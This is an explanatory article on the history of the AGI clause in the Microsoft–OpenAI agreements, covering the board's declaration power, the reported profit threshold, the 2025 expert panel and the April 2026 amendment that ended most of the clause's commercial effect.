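# The AGI clause in Microsoft's OpenAI agreements and Nadella's growth test

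## The original clause and how it worked, 2019–2023

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI. From 2019 Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when such a system existed. The two companies fought over the clause in 2024 and 2025, agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would check any declaration, and appear to have ended the clause's commercial effect in April 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has publicly proposed a very different test, an economy growing at 10 percent a year. Most of the contract text is still private, and some of its best-known terms have been described only in press reports.

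### The nonprofit, the cap and the three investments

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its work soon needed more computing power than donations could buy, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in this capped-profit company could earn up to a certain multiple of their investment. Anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

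In a warning box in its 2018 term sheet for the new company, OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". According to the same document, the board owed its legal duties to the nonprofit, not to investors. The term sheet came out in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's running list of exhibits, describes the term sheet.

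Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The best official description of what it got in return is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, an arrangement the companies loosened only in January 2025. Each company shared in the revenue the other made from the technology. The CMA redacted many passages at the companies' request but published the AGI exclusion, under which the licence does not extend to certain intellectual property, "including in relation to AGI", and OpenAI keeps exclusive rights over it.

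The cap was unlikely to limit Microsoft's returns for a long time. In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", in an email GeekWire found among more than 200 court documents. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the company's cumulative $13 billion investment, about seven times the money, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. The AGI clause, by contrast, could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology itself at any date.

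### Why each side signed

When it announced the first investment, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a great deal of capital for computing and that the obvious way to get it was to build a product, which would have meant "changing our focus". It planned instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal therefore covered OpenAI's intermediate results but not AGI, which the company existed to build. OpenAI's stated mission was that AGI should benefit all of humanity and that its "economic upside" should be "widely shared", which is hard to reconcile with licensing AGI exclusively to one of the largest companies in the world.

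OpenAI's founders also feared concentrated control. In a 2017 email to Musk, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that part of OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Both statements were about Musk, but the reasoning extends easily to a corporate partner. By 2023 Musk was applying it to Microsoft himself, texting that he worried the company would have "de facto control over AGI".

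The Decoder, summarising a December 2024 Financial Times report, says the clause had a stronger purpose, to keep AGI from commercial use altogether. The published terms only keep AGI from Microsoft and leave the exclusive rights with OpenAI, and none of them stops OpenAI from selling it.

Microsoft seems, from the court documents, to have accepted these terms because its executives had more immediate concerns than AGI. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that on a visit to OpenAI the year before he had seen no sign of an "immediate breakthrough in AGI". By June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work in-house. Nadella and Scott decided against that because they thought OpenAI's research on large language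 models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected the main financial gain to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rather than from the capped return.

None of these reasons depends on owning AGI. Microsoft wanted to catch up with Google and sell more cloud computing, and its own head of research saw no sign of AGI, so it gave up very little by letting OpenAI keep any AGI it built. This is an inference, because the emails GeekWire quotes about the 2019 deal are about Google, Azure and the profit cap, not the AGI exclusion.

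The clause was a minor concession in 2019, but it became a greater risk to Microsoft as the partnership grew and OpenAI became its main source of AI. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He testified that the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

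### How a declaration would have worked

Under the terms OpenAI published on its website, it alone could declare AGI. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," the company wrote. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reproduces the passage, which no longer appears in OpenAI's *Our structure*. The board was that of the nonprofit, and at the start of November 2023 it had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from inside the company, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo from outside.

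Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, although for more than three years it could have appointed one of the directors who would declare AGI. The CMA notes that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director, that Microsoft never used that right, and that the 2023 agreements did not include it.

The board was to apply the charter's definition of AGI. This is now certain for the 2019 contract, which became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), again a copy of a Verge report, quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is the charter's wording in the singular.

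The definition works as a statement of ambition but poorly as a contract term. "Most" could be measured by tasks, jobs or wages, with different results. Physical labour is economically valuable, so a system without a body might fail however clever it was. It is also unclear whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one, and whether a system still outperforms people if it costs more than they do.

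In its own announcement of the deal, OpenAI described AGI differently from the contract, as a system that could master a field to "world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A system that could write excellent physics papers and legal briefs but could not lay bricks or look after a patient would come close to the announcement's description but might well miss the contract's. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison remarks that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

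After a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would have had no claim on the new system. *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (Fanatical Futurist, 2023) quotes OpenAI's website, which said that Microsoft's licences and "other commercial terms" covered only "pre-AGI technology". Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's cross-examination in May 2026 also reported that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that a restructuring in 2025 added one. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that Nadella described the agreement as giving Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over OpenAI.

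What Microsoft would have kept is less clear. The published wording limits its licence to pre-AGI technology, and the CMA likewise describes a licence with an exclusion. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept its rights to every earlier model after AGI arrived. Willison describes the loss more broadly than the published wording does, writing that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". It is also unclear how much the earlier models would have been worth, since they would have had to compete with a system that outperformed people at most work.

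The financial consequences are even harder to determine. In a 2023 satire that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board writing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The contracts may have provided for roughly that, but the published terms do not show whether Microsoft's claim on profits would have survived an AGI declaration, or whether its revenue share was among the "other commercial terms" that would not apply to AGI.

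Microsoft had few formal ways to object to a finding that AGI existed. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", and Microsoft, with 85 percent of the money, held an effective veto. The examples GeekWire lists from the memo are changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and a merger or dissolution; they do not include a finding that AGI exists. Microsoft could presumably have argued in court that the system did not meet the definition, which was vague enough to leave plenty of room for dispute.

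Microsoft's informal power was much greater, as the events of November 2023 showed. The board fired Altman on 17 November and told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, most of the staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board. In the days between, Microsoft's executives texted Altman their opinions of possible directors. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. Still, the directors who held the sole power to declare AGI could not keep a chief executive out for a week. A declaration that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best system would probably have met at least as much resistance.

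The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. Microsoft was getting OpenAI's know-how as well as its models, and over the three deals it won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. Without the bar, it could have taken the last model before AGI, which it had the right to use, and tried to develop it into AGI on its own. The exact scope of the bar is not public, but the companies in effect confirmed that it had existed when they announced in October 2025 that Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently.

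### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion figure

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second, financial threshold called "sufficient AGI". The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, that a system would meet it if it could generate the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to Steven Levy, who wrote about the clause in Wired in July 2025, OpenAI needed only evidence that a system could earn that much. Microsoft had to agree that the evidence was good, but it could not unreasonably refuse.

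The threshold of about $100 billion makes sense as a measure of what OpenAI owed, though it is arbitrary as a measure of intelligence. If it equaled the investors' maximum return, Microsoft could lose access only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft off. Smith's projection of $92 billion suggests that Microsoft's own return made up most of the total, assuming that the two figures count the same thing. His memo also had a footnote with a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025, enough to roughly double the return in four years. If that increase applied to the cap, and the threshold followed the cap, the threshold would have risen each year, and OpenAI would have had to prove more the longer it waited.

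The CMA put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.5 billion, before costs, so any case for $100 billion in profit would have rested on projections of prices, costs and competition many years out. Reasonable people can reject such projections, so the duty not to refuse unreasonably would have constrained Microsoft less than it seems to.

Press accounts conflict on how this threshold related to the old one. The Information reported that, under the 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems with the required earning power. Levy wrote that both thresholds had to be met before OpenAI could cut Microsoft off. An earlier Wired report, from June 2025, described two separate triggers, a declaration by the board under the charter definition and a finding of sufficient AGI that needed Microsoft's approval.

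The disagreement matters most for a system that outperforms people at most work but earns modestly, perhaps because rivals have similar systems and prices have collapsed. The board could declare AGI and withhold that system from Microsoft on its own authority according to the June 2025 account, but not according to Levy or The Information. Whether OpenAI's board still held the decisive power after 2023 depends on which account is right.

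The Information and Levy are easier to reconcile than they first appear. "Only when" makes the profit test necessary but leaves room for the charter test as well. The quoted sentence does not have to mean that AGI is simply whatever can make $100 billion, a reading Willison wonders about. The June 2025 account differs from the other two, and OpenAI's website gives it weak support. In November 2023, months after the new agreement, the website still gave the decision to the board, and the passage did not mention profits or Microsoft's consent. The support is weak because a company's public summary of a secret contract can easily leave out an awkward condition.

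The contract released at the trial shows that the charter definition was in the deal from the beginning, so the profit test was a later addition or replacement. But the contract cannot settle the matter, because the 2021 agreements superseded those of 2019 and the companies amended and restated their terms again in January 2023. The CMA had access to the 2023 agreement and confirms that it still excluded AGI from the licence. The CMA's published decision, which is redacted, does not mention a profit threshold.

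Nadella did not seem troubled by this at the time. In May 2023, four months after the $10 billion investment, he told Levy that at superintelligence "all bets are off". That is reasonable for a machine that upends the whole economy, since losing a software licence would then be a small part of Microsoft's problems. But the clause could have taken effect well short of that point, while Microsoft still had ordinary customers paying for products built on OpenAI's models.

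## Disputes over the clause, 2024 to September 2025

In October 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had come to see the AGI clause as a way to win better terms from Microsoft. That claim came from one unnamed person familiar with the negotiations. The broader account of a strained partnership was much better supported, drawing on interviews with 19 people. A shortened version of the article, *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024), traces the trouble to the autumn of 2023. Altman had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more. Nadella was willing at first, but Microsoft held back after OpenAI's board fired Altman.

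OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 and wanted to renegotiate to get more computing power and cut its costs. Microsoft's executives worried that their AI work depended too much on OpenAI. In March 2024, Microsoft paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, an OpenAI competitor. Two people told reporters that Inflection's former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, was leading Microsoft's effort to replace OpenAI's services. On the record, Altman said OpenAI was "deeply grateful" for the partnership, and Microsoft's Kevin Scott said his company had kept investing in OpenAI at many points.

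### The December 2024 reports

On 6 December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the clause. Today in the Markets' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* reproduces the article, which cites "multiple people with knowledge of the discussions". OpenAI needed billions of dollars more, and the clause gave Microsoft, its largest investor, a reason not to invest further. The board was still discussing its options. Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI would not discuss the negotiations, but its chair, Bret Taylor, said that any restructuring would give the nonprofit "full value for its current stake" in the business.

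Two days before the article appeared, Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI intended "to treat AGI as a mile marker along the way". This was a considerable change of attitude, since under the 2019 contract Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI.

The October and December reports can be reconciled if OpenAI's executives valued the clause as a threat but were ready to drop it in return for more money or a smaller Microsoft stake. Otherwise the reports look inconsistent, because a company would not normally give away its best bargaining tool.

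Later that month, The Information disclosed the profit threshold, which made OpenAI's threat look weaker. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have struggled to show that any of its systems could earn $100 billion.

A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost little from a declaration before 2030. Most later reporting contradicts the source's account. In June 2025, The Information described Microsoft's access as running through 2030, with a declaration by OpenAI's board as "the only risk". Both companies also spent much of 2025 fighting over the clause, which would be odd if it had no force until 2030.

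### Microsoft's veto over the restructuring

OpenAI announced on 27 December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. It wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise far more money and eventually sell shares to the public. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the nonprofit would remain a key part of the structure and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose board may weigh goals besides shareholders' returns.

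Microsoft had to approve the conversion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, confirmed in a deposition that the company's veto over "Major Decisions" covered it, according to GeekWire. At the 2026 trial, GeekWire reported, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft's share of the for-profit company's capital had at one point reached 98 percent, and said that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. Because OpenAI had a deadline, even a delay in approval could harm it.

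Investors in OpenAI's two latest funding rounds had made their money conditional on the conversion, and their equity would become debt if it failed. The Financial Times reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investor that led the most recent round, could cut its $30 billion contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of 2025. GeekWire interpreted the court filings to mean that the SoftBank-led financing could not go ahead at all without the conversion.

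It is debatable how much SoftBank's deadline threatened OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *OpenAI & Microsoft Agree to Agree, Tentatively*, thought SoftBank would be "crazy" to walk away, because it could still invest at a $300 billion valuation while shares were selling at $500 billion. People close to OpenAI also expected investors to stay. But OpenAI could hardly plan its spending on the assumption that SoftBank would not enforce the deadline.

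The main argument about price was how much of the new company Microsoft should own once its capped claim on profits became ordinary shares. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation helped Microsoft because the same claim would make up a larger fraction of the company. Proposals for the stake ranged from 20 to 49 percent.

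### June 2025

The dispute became public in June 2025, four months after Nadella proposed economic growth as a better test of AGI. On 16 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering the "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) pointed out that this could backfire by leading regulators to scrutinize OpenAI too.

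The immediate dispute was about Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI reportedly planned to buy. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI acquired, and Microsoft already owned GitHub, which made a rival product. OpenAI suggested that both companies might avoid trouble with regulators if Microsoft went without Windsurf's technology. Axios also listed the AGI clause as a "big sticking point".

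On 18 June the Financial Times reported in *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks if the two sides could not agree, citing people with knowledge of its plans. According to the article, Microsoft could fall back on its existing contract, which gave it OpenAI's technology until 2030, exclusive rights to sell access to the models, and a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue up to $92 billion. A person close to Microsoft said that it was "happy with the current contract" and would "run it through". A person close to OpenAI complained that Microsoft was holding out to put pressure on the start-up.

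The AGI clause mattered so much because Microsoft could wait until 2030 and keep everything unless OpenAI's board declared AGI first. OpenAI could not force Microsoft to approve the restructuring, but it could make waiting seem riskier.

The Wall Street Journal reported in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had considered invoking the clause over an AI coding agent, a system that writes and tests software largely on its own. Such an agent would have been hard to fit under the charter's definition, because programming is a small part of the world's paid work. An agent that beat every programmer alive would not necessarily have outperformed people at nursing, teaching or construction. OpenAI would have had to argue that enough other work could be turned into software, or rely on its board's authority to decide. It would also have needed Microsoft's agreement if the profit threshold applied.

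Even a weak case could have been useful to OpenAI. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, and its customers would have wanted to know whether the next model was coming. Months of litigation over the meaning of AGI would have left them unsure. But the same litigation would probably have run past OpenAI's own deadline. Microsoft would also have had little reason to approve the restructuring just after losing its access, so the threat was most useful to OpenAI if it was never carried out.

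OpenAI's board would have made the declaration, and Microsoft executives had influenced who sat on it. When Altman returned in November 2023, Nadella and Scott each vetoed candidates for the new board by text message, Scott with a "strong strong no". But Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined even though Brad Smith had called him "too risky". Even so, a board formed this way was perhaps less likely to cut Microsoft off.

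By late June the two companies openly disagreed about the clause, according to leaks from them. The Information reported on 25 June that Microsoft wanted it removed and that OpenAI had so far refused. Arab News carried a Reuters summary of that report, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). A week earlier, the Financial Times had written that the clause would probably be removed. Both reports could be accurate, since OpenAI might have refused to drop the clause until Microsoft offered enough in return.

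The companies' public comments do not help establish which of these accounts is right. In a joint statement given to Axios, the Financial Times and Reuters, they called the partnership "long-term" and "productive" and said they were optimistic, but did not mention AGI.

### The "Five Levels" paper

Wired reported in late June 2025 that OpenAI had not published a research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that might have made it harder to declare AGI. OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale a year earlier. The Decoder reported at the time that the levels were chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems at a human level; agents, which can take actions; "innovators", which make inventions; and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Managers told staff in July 2024 that OpenAI was about to reach the second level.

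It was unclear where AGI belonged on this scale. The Decoder equated the charter's definition with level five. Fortune (2024) asked whether it might be level four, or a sixth level that OpenAI had not described. The answer would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, because an AI that helps invent a drug could arrive years before one that can run a drug company.

The draft that Wired described dated from September 2024 and defined its levels by the difficulty of the tasks a system could do. A level-one system used language fluently and handled a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A level-two system could do work that might take a trained expert an hour. The draft placed most of OpenAI's models at level one, with some approaching level two. It gave no single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the concept was too vague and too binary.

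Some of Wired's sources understandably thought the paper could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. If OpenAI had published a scale that placed its own models near the bottom and then announced AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers would have cited the scale against it. They could also have cited OpenAI's researchers on the vagueness of AGI, which would have been awkward because the contract required the board to say whether AGI existed.

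OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect its ability to declare AGI. It described the five levels as an early attempt at classification and said the document was not a scientific research paper. Another source told Wired that the paper had fallen short of OpenAI's technical standards. That is plausible, since companies often abandon drafts and such a scale is hard to turn into measurements. The press had also reported the earlier version of the scale in July 2024, so shelving the paper could not have hidden the basic idea. But OpenAI could disown a slide from a staff meeting much more easily than a finished paper with its researchers' names on it, and the evidence does not establish its motive.

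### The September memorandum

At the end of July neither company would discuss the talks on the record. Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025) cited sources who thought reports of a rift were overblown but described high tensions. The Windsurf purchase had collapsed by then. Microsoft still wanted continued access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI wanted its restructuring and the freedom to sell through other cloud providers, such as Amazon. Microsoft also had reason to settle because Azure was bringing in $75 billion a year, a significant part of it thanks to OpenAI, and a partner short of money would have hurt Microsoft's business too.

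On 11 September 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same three-sentence statement, saying they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and were working on a definitive agreement. The statement gave no terms, and the companies refused to reveal any to Axios. Its article *OpenAI and Microsoft reach tentative deal to revise partnership* (2025) relied on unnamed sources for what each side had gained. Taylor said separately that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion.

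Court filings later revealed some of the memorandum's terms. According to GeekWire, it gave the companies 45 days to finish the contract and set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, close to the roughly 33 percent that OpenAI had reportedly offered in June in exchange for Microsoft's rights to future profits. The Information reported at the time that OpenAI might also cut the share of revenue it paid Microsoft from 20 percent to around 8 percent by 2030.

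The New York Times reported that the clause remained in the new agreement "but has been modified", again citing a single anonymous person. Siegler, who quotes the passage, guessed that Microsoft would now be free to pursue AGI itself and would keep some access to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. The contract that the companies signed in October included both terms.

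## The October 2025 agreement and the April 2026 amendment

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had signed a new contract. They kept the contract private, but a joint post on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2025) listed its main terms. That list is the fullest official account of the AGI clause from any period. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

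Microsoft also agreed to the restructuring that OpenAI needed. Microsoft's capped claim on profits became a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. None of the published terms ties those shares to AGI, so if OpenAI built AGI and profited from it, Microsoft would share in the gains as a shareholder.

### What still depended on AGI

The biggest change was to the licence, which had always excluded AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain the guardrails.

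Microsoft could still lose a lot at AGI, when its licence would stop being exclusive and Azure would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Azure kept its exclusive right to the API until AGI. Fortune (2025) was therefore too broad in reporting that the deal ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

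OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". This wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI would still have owed Microsoft a share of its earlier revenue after verification.

The most confusing term covers research IP, which the companies defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft would keep its rights to these methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP excludes model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. After AGI, Microsoft could therefore have run and adapted OpenAI's models but would have had no right to learn how OpenAI made the new ones. Some press reports wrongly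 counted the weights as research IP.

Research IP does, however, include "models intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI built AGI and never released it, Microsoft's rights to that system might have ended as soon as the panel confirmed it was AGI. The published wording is unclear on whether the weights of such a model count as research IP because the model is internal, or are excluded because they are weights.

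This could easily have mattered. In the autumn of 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder. OpenAI would have obvious reasons to keep such a system for its own use, at least at first.

Microsoft also won the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", presumably a limit on the computing power it could use. The companies did not give a figure but said the thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Training runs grow quickly, so they might soon have approached that limit.

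The compute thresholds applied until AGI was "declared", while the revenue share and the research rights lasted until the panel had verified it. If the contract uses the same wording, a declaration by OpenAI would have freed Microsoft from them even if the panel later rejected it, which would have given OpenAI at least one reason not to declare AGI lightly.

### The panel

The companies never published who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members or how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* assumes that the two companies would choose the experts, which is likely, though the announcement does not confirm it. According to the same article, Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

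The standard the panel would apply is also secret. The 2025 contract could contain the charter's definition, the reported profit threshold, both or something new. The choice affects which experts the panel would need. It would want labour economists as well as computer scientists to decide whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and people who can forecast prices and costs to decide whether a system could earn $100 billion.

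Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process by declaring AGI, so neither Microsoft nor the panel could force a declaration if OpenAI delayed. This fits the two companies' interests. Verified AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusivity, which gave OpenAI good commercial reasons to declare it early and Microsoft good reasons to resist. They therefore needed someone to check for premature declarations.

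### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published a joint statement saying that these deals did not change their own arrangement. They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers. They also wrote that the "contractual definition" of AGI and "the process for determining if it has been ..." remained the same. The contract therefore contained a definition of AGI, and the clause was still in force at the end of February.

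Exactly two months later the companies changed the deal. In a post of 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with these main terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally ship first on Azure.
- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.
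- OpenAI keeps paying its revenue share to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap.

Willison wrote that "as far as I can tell" the phrase about technology progress was a declaration that the AGI clause was dead, and he noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The post itself never mentions AGI.

Their reading can be checked against the October terms. What Microsoft stood to lose at AGI included its exclusive licence, Azure's exclusivity on the API and the revenue share. Microsoft gave up both kinds of exclusivity in April, so AGI can no longer end them, and the revenue share now has a fixed end date. These three terms made up nearly all of the clause's commercial effect.

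The post does not mention research IP, the compute thresholds or the panel. An amendment usually leaves in place the terms it does not change, so Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods may still end when a panel verifies AGI. But the companies may have deleted these terms without announcing it.

The best evidence that they did comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On 3 September 2026, at a briefing for the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, reporters asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. The newsletter Tech Trenches quotes him as replying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a similar account from The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

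Taken literally, Brockman's answer covers research IP too, which would leave the panel with nothing to do. But he was answering a reporter's question and may have meant only the payments. It seems very likely that AGI no longer affects the payments, and somewhat likely that it no longer affects anything in the contract.

The companies did not publish the cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028, two years before the payments are due to end. At the reported rate of 20 percent, that cap corresponds to $190 billion of OpenAI's revenue. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's share was capped at $92 billion. If the two figures cover the same payments, which is uncertain, Microsoft accepted a cap less than half as large in exchange for payments that a declaration of AGI could not end.

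OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a known maximum is easier to explain to investors than payments that end on an unnamed panel's decision. The companies' explanation was that the amendment brought "greater predictability".

### Later disclosures

Microsoft's filings add little about AGI. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, names OpenAI as a long-term strategic partner. The report warns that a partnership can end early or need renegotiation if the agreement "fails to adequately anticipate changing circumstances", and that changes in Microsoft's access to other companies' technology could hurt its business. Neither warning mentions AGI, nor does the accounting note on the OpenAI investment.

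The filings do show how large the relationship has become. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports $10 billion in the following quarter alone, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Both totals include the revenue share and OpenAI's other business with Microsoft, such as its cloud bills. None of the published AGI terms would have ended that other business.

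A prospectus from OpenAI would probably describe the contract in more detail. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had submitted one to the US securities regulator, but confidentially. It had earlier named its dependence on Microsoft as a business risk in a private document resembling a prospectus. *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes OpenAI's statement that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

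In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again. The change in its headline is the loss of exclusivity that the companies had announced in April, so the article appears to be a late account of the amendment rather than evidence of a third agreement.

### If OpenAI declared AGI tomorrow

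Suppose OpenAI declares AGI in December 2026, based on a system it plans to sell, and everyone who must agree under the contract does. The table shows what would happen to Microsoft under each set of terms.

| | Original terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AGI system | None | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Probably survives for earlier models | Ends | Microsoft has already given it up |
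| Research methods | None for AGI | Access ends four years early | Not public |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | Unclear | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |
| Claim on OpenAI's profits | Unclear | Keeps its shares | Keeps its shares |

Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost the technology after AGI. Under the October terms, it would have kept the technology but lost income and exclusivity. Under the April terms, the only possible loss known from either company's public statements is access to research methods. The April post does not repeat the October wording about models made after AGI, but it does not narrow the licence either.

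The result changes if OpenAI keeps the system for its own use. Microsoft would have had no right to it under the original terms, and quite possibly none under the October terms, which made an exception for internal models. Whether the April amendment kept that exception is unknown.

### Was the clause worth keeping?

Levy has argued that deleting the clause removes a useful public benchmark. This argument has some merit, because OpenAI's executives had reason to be careful about calling a model AGI while billions of dollars depended on the term, and Microsoft had reason to object if they did.

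They were less careful at the Astra launch, where Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but would leave users to decide about Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

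OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that comes fairly close to the charter's definition of AGI. It covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, although it published many other scores. The newsletter concedes that a high score would not have proved AGI, since the tasks are short and real jobs last for months, but a panel applying the charter's definition would surely have asked for the result.

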